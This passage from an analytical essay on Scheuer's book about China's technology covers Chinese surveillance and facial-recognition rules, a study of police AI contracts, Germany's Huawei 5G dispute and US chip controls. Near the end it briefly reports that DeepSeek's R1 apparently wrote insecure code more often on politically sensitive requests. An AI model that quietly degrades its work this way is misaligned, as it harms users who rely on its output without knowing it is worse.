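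Scheuer's claim that facial recognition worked even in large crowds slightly overstated what the technology could do. In *Sieren's China*, Sieren (2018) described police glasses that could pick out faces at Zhengzhou railway station. In April 2018, police in Nanchang arrested a wanted man at a pop concert with tens of thousands of visitors, but the cameras had recognised him at the entrance, where people pass one at a time. In a talk for bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, Ohlberg judged that cameras able to recognise many faces at once were not yet suitable for mass use.

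The gapless profiles Scheuer described came closest to reality in Xinjiang, where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang and found that officers used it to collect details as minor as unusual household electricity use and to pick out people for investigation. This surveillance had little to do with social credit, so a German reader who worried mainly about a score would have overlooked it.

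Since then the government has written much of the police's access into law. The State Council's *公共安全视频图像信息系统管理条例* (2025), a regulation on security cameras in public places, took effect in April 2025. Shopping centres, schools, hospitals, parks and stations must install cameras in the areas that matter for public security. They must tell the local police the number and location of their cameras and keep the footage for at least 30 days. The police and other state bodies may view and copy the footage when they need it for their legal duties.

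This is very close to what Scheuer said the police wanted, but the regulation does not require a live connection to the police, and it bans cameras inside hotel rooms, dormitory rooms, toilets and changing rooms. It also forbids state bodies to take more footage than their duties require, but officers who break this rule are disciplined by their own superiors or another government department.

A second set of rules, in force since June 2025, covers facial recognition. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), a company needs a specific purpose and a real need before it processes people's faces. It must explain what it is doing and normally keep the data on the device that recorded it. It may not make a face scan the only way to prove one's identity if another method would work, so a building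 like Mao Ya's should offer residents another way in. Companies that store the faces of 100,000 people have to register with the authorities.

These rules protect people against shops, landlords and apps, but they restrict the police much less. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued them jointly with the internet regulator. The rules allow facial recognition cameras in public places if public security requires them, and the police help to supervise compliance. Other laws and regulations can override the duties to inform people and to keep the data on the device. The rules do not apply to research or to training algorithms, which is a large exception for AI companies. They also encourage companies to check identities against the national population database so that companies store fewer faces. This should reduce leaks, and it makes companies rely more on state records.

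### Do police contracts make AI companies stronger?

Scheuer's wider point is that China's technology companies and its surveillance state strengthen each other. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for this. Its four economists tested the idea for facial recognition, using three sets of records. They collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from news reports. They also found 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with facial recognition companies, among almost three million government contracts. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, nearly the population of the province. Finally, they counted the software that 7,837 facial recognition companies had registered with the industry ministry.

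The economists first looked at whether unrest makes the police buy more software. They compared each prefecture, an area usually centred on a city, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both, so the economists also used the weather. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to change how much software they buy. Local weather alone predicted little, so they combined it with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day.

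The effect was almost twice as large, at 0.38, but I would not put much weight on the difference. The method divides the data at random, and the median over 100 different divisions was only 0.24, which is close to the simpler estimate and still suggests that the police were responding to unrest.

The technology also seems to have reduced unrest. Weather that favours unrest had about a quarter less effect where the police had bought one standard deviation more of the technology. The reduction was at least half where they had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. Police departments that bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers and gave more of the new ones desk jobs. The evidence that purchases reduced unrest is statistically weaker than the evidence that unrest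 led to purchases.

The last step matters most for Scheuer. Beraja and colleagues followed companies that won their first police contract in a place with recent unrest. Over two years these companies released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent, and about half of the additional products were for commercial customers. A police contract brings in money and often large amounts of data, which a company can use to improve products it sells to shops or banks. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, though the economists found only 176 export deals.

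Money may explain much of this. Companies with police contracts released about ten more products than companies with contracts from other public bodies in the same places. Once the economists allowed for company size and contract value, the gap fell to four products, which was too small to distinguish from chance in one of their two versions of the analysis. They also infer the political motive from the timing of a contract, since no police department states it. They do not claim that repression is the main source of China's strength in AI.

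Even so, the study supports Scheuer's view that the state gains control and the companies gain better products. That view fits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent less well than he might have expected, because most of the companies in the data were specialists such as Yitu or camera makers such as Hikvision, and only a few were units of large groups like Baidu. The data also end before ChatGPT. DeepSeek started with a hedge fund's money, so police contracts explain China's strength in facial recognition better than they explain how it caught up in language models.

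## Huawei, chips and Europe's choice between two technology powers

In the foreword to the 2021 paperback, Scheuer warns that two technology worlds may form. Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple would shape one, and Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi the other. For two decades, technology had seemed to bring countries closer together. His example is the iPhone, which Apple designs in California and has assembled in China. Europe now stands between the two worlds and, he writes, looks "planlos" (without a plan).

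### Scheuer's two worlds

Huawei is Scheuer's main case. For the paperback he added a chapter that presents telecommunications as the basis of the digital economy, and placed it before the chapters on trade and payments. It describes how Huawei became one of the world's most important network suppliers and looks at its ties to the Chinese state. The closing chapter, "Europas fehlende Antwort" ("Europe's missing answer"), was already in the first edition. In the two forewords he diagnoses the problem but offers no remedy. He writes that many European countries, including Germany, are still struggling to find a clear position on Huawei.

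SWP's *5G and the US–China Tech Rivalry* (2019) had already reached the same diagnosis, describing Europe as "caught on its back foot". The political scientist Maximilian Mayer still thought so in 2026. In an interview that the University of Bonn summarises in CASSIS's *Europe Has No China Plan w/ Maximillian Mayer* (2026), he blames political fragmentation and tensions with Washington more than a lack of money or military strength.

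Germany had not always been so hesitant. In his first edition, Scheuer describes how the United States fought the founding of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a Chinese project, in 2015. Angela Merkel ignored Washington's threats, and Germany became the bank's fourth-largest shareholder, paying about 900 million dollars and guaranteeing another 3.6 billion. Joining the bank did not require Germany to give up anything American. The decision is harder for network equipment and chips, because the US government has tried to make other countries choose between the two powers.

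The two worlds are also less separate than Scheuer's list of companies suggests. He counts Xiaomi as part of the Chinese world and describes its shop in Düsseldorf, but the phones Xiaomi sells in Europe run Google's Android. Huawei is a better example of a company outside the American world, because the US government cut it off from Google's apps in 2019. Its share of the European phone market then fell from around 20 percent to around 2 percent. Rühlig (2025), in *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe revisited*, attributes the fall to security concerns. The missing apps are probably a bigger reason, since few Europeans want a phone without Google Maps or YouTube.

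### The German dispute over Huawei

The dispute began in the summer of 2018, when Australia excluded Chinese suppliers from its 5G mobile network. Within weeks, Huawei's representatives in Berlin were asking the German government for an assurance that it would not do the same. A ministry official later told Rühlig that nobody at the ministry saw a reason to consider a ban, because the mobile operators called Huawei a reliable partner. In October 2018 the government told the Greens in parliament that it had no legal basis for excluding a supplier and did not plan to create one.

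According to Internationale Politik's *Neue Welt der Daten* (2019), Huawei's critics worried both that its equipment might be insecure and that Europe would depend on China for decades. A mobile network needs regular maintenance and software updates, usually from the company that sold it, so a supplier under pressure from Beijing could spy or threaten to switch off parts of the network.

Huawei answers that its employees own it, but a trade union runs the ownership plan, and staff elect representatives from a list that others draw up through an opaque process. Article 7 of China's intelligence law obliges every organisation to assist intelligence work. The Wall Street Journal estimated that Huawei had received up to 75 billion dollars in state support over 25 years, mostly in loans and tax breaks. None of this proves that Huawei has spied for the state, but the company would find it hard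 to refuse if asked.

In January 2020 Handelsblatt reported that the German foreign ministry believed it had proof that Huawei had worked with China's security authorities. According to Reuters' *Huawei says German report it colluded with Chinese intelligence*, the newspaper quoted a confidential ministry document that called intelligence passed on by US officials at the end of 2019 a "smoking gun". Huawei replied that the article repeated "old, unfounded allegations" without concrete evidence, and that it had never compromised its customers' networks. The ministry declined to comment.

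Members of parliament from the far-right AfD asked the federal government about the document that September. In its reply, *Möglicher Ausschluss von Huawei beim Aufbau des deutschen 5G-Netzwerkes*, the government planned no law against particular companies and no general exclusion in advance. It refused to discuss confidential talks and classified part of its answer, so the public still cannot judge the American evidence. The foreign ministry found that evidence convincing, which is a reason to take it seriously, but the Americans who supplied it were also campaigning for a ban.

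Germany's federal office for information security, the BSI, took the opposite view from the foreign ministry. Its president, Arne Schönbohm, said in 2019 that it was "irrelevant" for risk management whether a part came from China, Korea or Sweden. The BSI used Huawei technology in its own offices, and according to German media reports its later tests found no hidden backdoors. British inspectors had also found no deliberate backdoor, but they did find poor software engineering that Huawei was slow to fix. Such tests help detect bad engineering, but they are much weaker evidence about a supplier's future conduct, because the next update can change software that passed.

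Deutsche Telekom had the most to lose from a ban. It warned of an "Armageddon" if it had to build 5G without Huawei, and Vodafone's German head predicted a delay of up to five years. The operators also threatened to demand compensation. Rühlig objects that Telekom's American subsidiary built its 5G network without any Huawei equipment. This shows that other suppliers are good enough, but it is weak evidence about the cost of removing equipment that already works, which was the German operators' problem.

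Telekom's dealings with Huawei made its warnings look more self-interested. In July 2020 Handelsblatt cited internal documents showing that the company had deepened its partnership with Huawei despite warnings from security authorities (Reuters, *Deutsche Telekom intensifies partnership with Huawei*, 2020). Telekom had also signed a secret contract under which Huawei stockpiled parts in European warehouses in case of American sanctions. So the company took the political risk seriously enough to prepare for it, while the state, which holds about 30 percent of its shares, was telling parliament that it had no plans to exclude Huawei.

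Scheuer's job is not enough evidence to credit him with these scoops. Reuters names the newspaper but not its reporters, and Rühlig singles out Scheuer's colleague Dana Heide for her critical coverage of the government's policy.

The carmakers' interests also weighed against excluding Huawei, since Germany sold many cars in China and the Chinese ambassador, Wu Ken, had said in 2019 that exclusion would have "consequences". Peter Altmaier, then economics minister, asked what would happen if other countries decided not to trust French wine. Van Scherpenberg (2020), in *Huawei*, treats the affair as a key conflict in the strategic rivalry between Washington and Beijing. On this reading, Germany was drawn into a dispute between two other countries. This explains the American pressure well, but Germany would have had to think about its dependence on Huawei even without that pressure.

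### From the 2024 agreement to a wider ban

Parliament passed a new IT security law in 2021 that mostly postponed the decision. The government could exclude Huawei only if the chancellery and the interior, foreign and economics ministries all agreed. Suppliers also had to declare that their critical parts were trustworthy.

In July 2024 the government signed a contract with Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. By the end of 2026 the three companies must remove critical Chinese components from the core network, the central computers that route calls and data. By 2029 they must replace Chinese technology in the software that manages the antennas and base stations.

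Rühlig shows that this changed little, although ministers called it a decisive step. The operators' core networks were already almost free of Chinese parts. The second step affects management software but no hardware, and it is usually read as allowing Huawei's own software to keep running inside the base stations. Chinese suppliers had about 60 percent of the German market for this part of the network, and analysts expected them to keep that share until at least 2028. The operators can also cite the contract in court if a later government wants further restrictions.

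Other European countries moved faster than Germany. Sweden banned Chinese equipment outright. France issued licences for only three to eight years, so an operator buying from Huawei risked losing its permission before the equipment wore out. Some of these countries decided while operators were replacing old equipment anyway, an advantage Germany lost by waiting.

The debate resumed after a failure of the railway's radio system stopped trains in June 2026. Security politicians called for a ban on Chinese parts in critical infrastructure, according to dpa-AFX's *Forderungen nach Verbot chinesischer Teile in kritischer Infrastruktur* (2026). In early November, Handelsblatt reported that the interior ministry was preparing wider restrictions. Semlali (2026), in *L’Allemagne envisage d’élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois*, explains that the network regulator may class 5G base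 stations as especially sensitive for the first time. This would close the largest gap in the 2024 agreement, but it would be expensive because operators often cannot replace individual Huawei parts with ones from Nokia or Ericsson. The ministry also wants to keep risky suppliers out of 6G from the start, which should cost much less.

The European Union is trying to settle the matter for all its member states. Its 2020 guidelines on 5G security were strict but voluntary. *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) reports that the European Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act in January 2026. The Commission wanted operators to remove high-risk equipment within 36 months. Spain asked for four years, but the European Parliament cut the period to two, according to El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026).

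The heads of 17 European telecoms companies replied that the cost would use up the money for 5G and 6G. *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, covered their statement favourably. In November, Telekom urged the German government to resist the law, according to Seyfferth's *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act* (2026).

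By the end of that month the member states had reportedly dropped the plan to designate whole countries as cyber security risks, though Huawei would still face limits in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine* (2026). The retreat is partly symbolic, since governments can restrict a company without designating its country a risk. Still, the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese suppliers diverged that autumn. El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026) describes Germany clearing the way to expel Huawei while Spain kept it. Scheuer's complaint about a missing plan still applies to Europe, but less to Germany than it did in 2020.

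### American controls on chips

In May 2019, while Germans were debating what Huawei could sell them, the US government put the company on a trade blacklist, which meant American companies needed a licence to sell to it. Walsroder Zeitung's *Hochrisiko Huawei* (2026) wrongly describes the list as a ban on importing Huawei's products. The US later extended the controls to China as a whole.

| Date | What the US government did |
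|---|---|
| May 2019 | Required a licence for American sales to Huawei |
| May and August 2020 | Extended this to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools |
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced AI chips, and the machines to make advanced chips, for all of China |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits on AI chips |
| December 2024 | Added the fast memory that AI chips need |
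| April to August 2025 | Stopped Nvidia's H20 chip, then allowed it for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Announced sales of the stronger H200 to approved buyers, for 25 percent |

The 2022 rules covered chips that were both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore built a version for China, the H800, that computed almost as well but exchanged data more slowly. A year later officials dropped the test for data exchange and looked at computing power alone, so the rules covered the H800 too. By then Chinese companies had bought many H800s. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train the model on which it built R1.

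Europe has power in the contest over chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and under American pressure the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Scheuer leaves out this kind of power when he describes a Europe without a plan, though the Netherlands has mostly used it to support an American policy.

The best evidence that the controls slow China comes from Chinese buyers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia sells. Smuggling is further evidence, since few people would pay a premium and risk prison for American chips if Chinese ones were just as good and easy to get.

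Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News. Newsweek reported from the same hearing that Huang said Nvidia had complied with the export controls, and that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Huang's admission weakens the argument that China's progress in AI proves the controls are useless, because some of that progress may rest on chips that the controls should have stopped.

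Huang has long argued the opposite, that the controls hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. In August 2023 Huawei surprised Washington with a phone whose advanced processor was made in a Chinese factory. By October 2025 Huang said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. He has an obvious interest in selling there, but the Chinese government's behaviour supports his argument. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 in China again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. If the Chinese government expects another ban, it would rather have companies get used to Huawei's chips, even if they are worse.

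China wanted its own chip industry well before 2019, as Made in China 2025 shows, so the controls sped up an existing policy. They can slow Chinese AI now and strengthen Chinese chipmakers later. Whether that helps the United States overall depends mainly on how much the next few years matter. Even a short delay could be very valuable if AI soon brings a decisive military or economic advantage, but a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry would be a serious drawback if the contest lasts decades. The strongest Chinese model is only months behind the American leaders, which suggests that any delay has been modest, although nobody knows how close it would be with free access to chips.

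The US chip controls are the strongest evidence for Scheuer's thesis that two worlds are forming. But they don't fit it neatly, because the US government keeps changing its mind about how far apart it wants those worlds to be. No article on the controls under Scheuer's name has turned up. In the 2020 foreword, he writes only that the US government had declared a "digital cold war" on Huawei.

### Europe's options in AI

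European companies can rely on American models, which are the best, and a company that uses a worse one may fall behind competitors that don't. The United States is also an ally with independent courts. But relying on its models is risky because access depends on American politics. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after Washington imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had cut off its services to the court, but the case alarmed European officials who keep their files on American servers.

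Chinese open-weight models reduce that danger, because no government can switch off a copy that a company runs on its own computers. Huawei's base stations, by contrast, need the supplier's help for years. Running a copy this way also keeps a user's data out of China, whereas DeepSeek's own app sends it there. Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google in June 2025 for transferring Germans' data to China unlawfully.

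American companies have noticed these advantages too. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that Chinese open-weight models had spread through American business, The Record reported. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users. The chairs consider the trend a security risk and think removing the models later would take years. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

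The warning about removal recalls the German dispute, but it is less convincing for models than for mobile networks, because a company can often replace a model by changing some software and testing it again. The risk in the model itself is harder to dismiss. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code up to 50 percent more often when a request mentioned subjects that are sensitive for the Communist Party. This need not be deliberate, since training a model to avoid certain subjects can have odd side effects, but a buyer would not find it by reading the model's parameters. European companies that work for the US government may also have to give up Chinese models, whatever they think of the risk.

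Europe could build its own AI models. Europeans would then control a technology that their offices, hospitals and armies may soon depend on, and would keep engineers who otherwise move to California. France and Germany jointly called for more technological independence at a Berlin summit in November 2025, according to DW's *Europe considers cutting out Huawei and China for good* (2025). European companies can attract large investments, as France's Mistral did in 2025 when ASML invested 1.3 billion euros in it. But Aleph Alpha, the Heidelberg company that was Germany's best-known hope, gave up competing with the large general models in 2024 because its founder no longer thought having a European model was enough to build a business on. Even with its own models, Europe would still depend on others for chips, which for now means Nvidia.

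Specialising in industrial AI would make use of German strengths. Machine builders and carmakers hold records of how their equipment behaves and fails, which American laboratories cannot simply collect from the internet. They also have customers who will pay for a machine that breaks down less often. But China is competing for the same customers, and its factories also produce a great deal of industrial data. Wessling and Bartsch (2026) write in *Germany* that China has been catching up in fields where Germany traditionally led, and that German politicians and companies are pursuing different strategies in response.

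These options are easier to combine than the debate about sovereignty suggests. A German machine builder can add its own data and software to another company's model, as long as it can replace the model when prices or politics change. Telekom already mixes suppliers on a large scale. In November 2025, while its mobile network still contained Huawei equipment, it announced a billion-euro data centre for industrial AI in Munich with up to 10,000 Nvidia chips. For most companies, this flexibility seems more realistic than independence. But if both powers restricted access at once, Europe would still lack a model of its own, and only governments are likely to pay for protection against that.

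We found no statement in which Scheuer chooses among these options. His demand in *Der Masterplan* that Germany hurry to keep up is compatible with all four.
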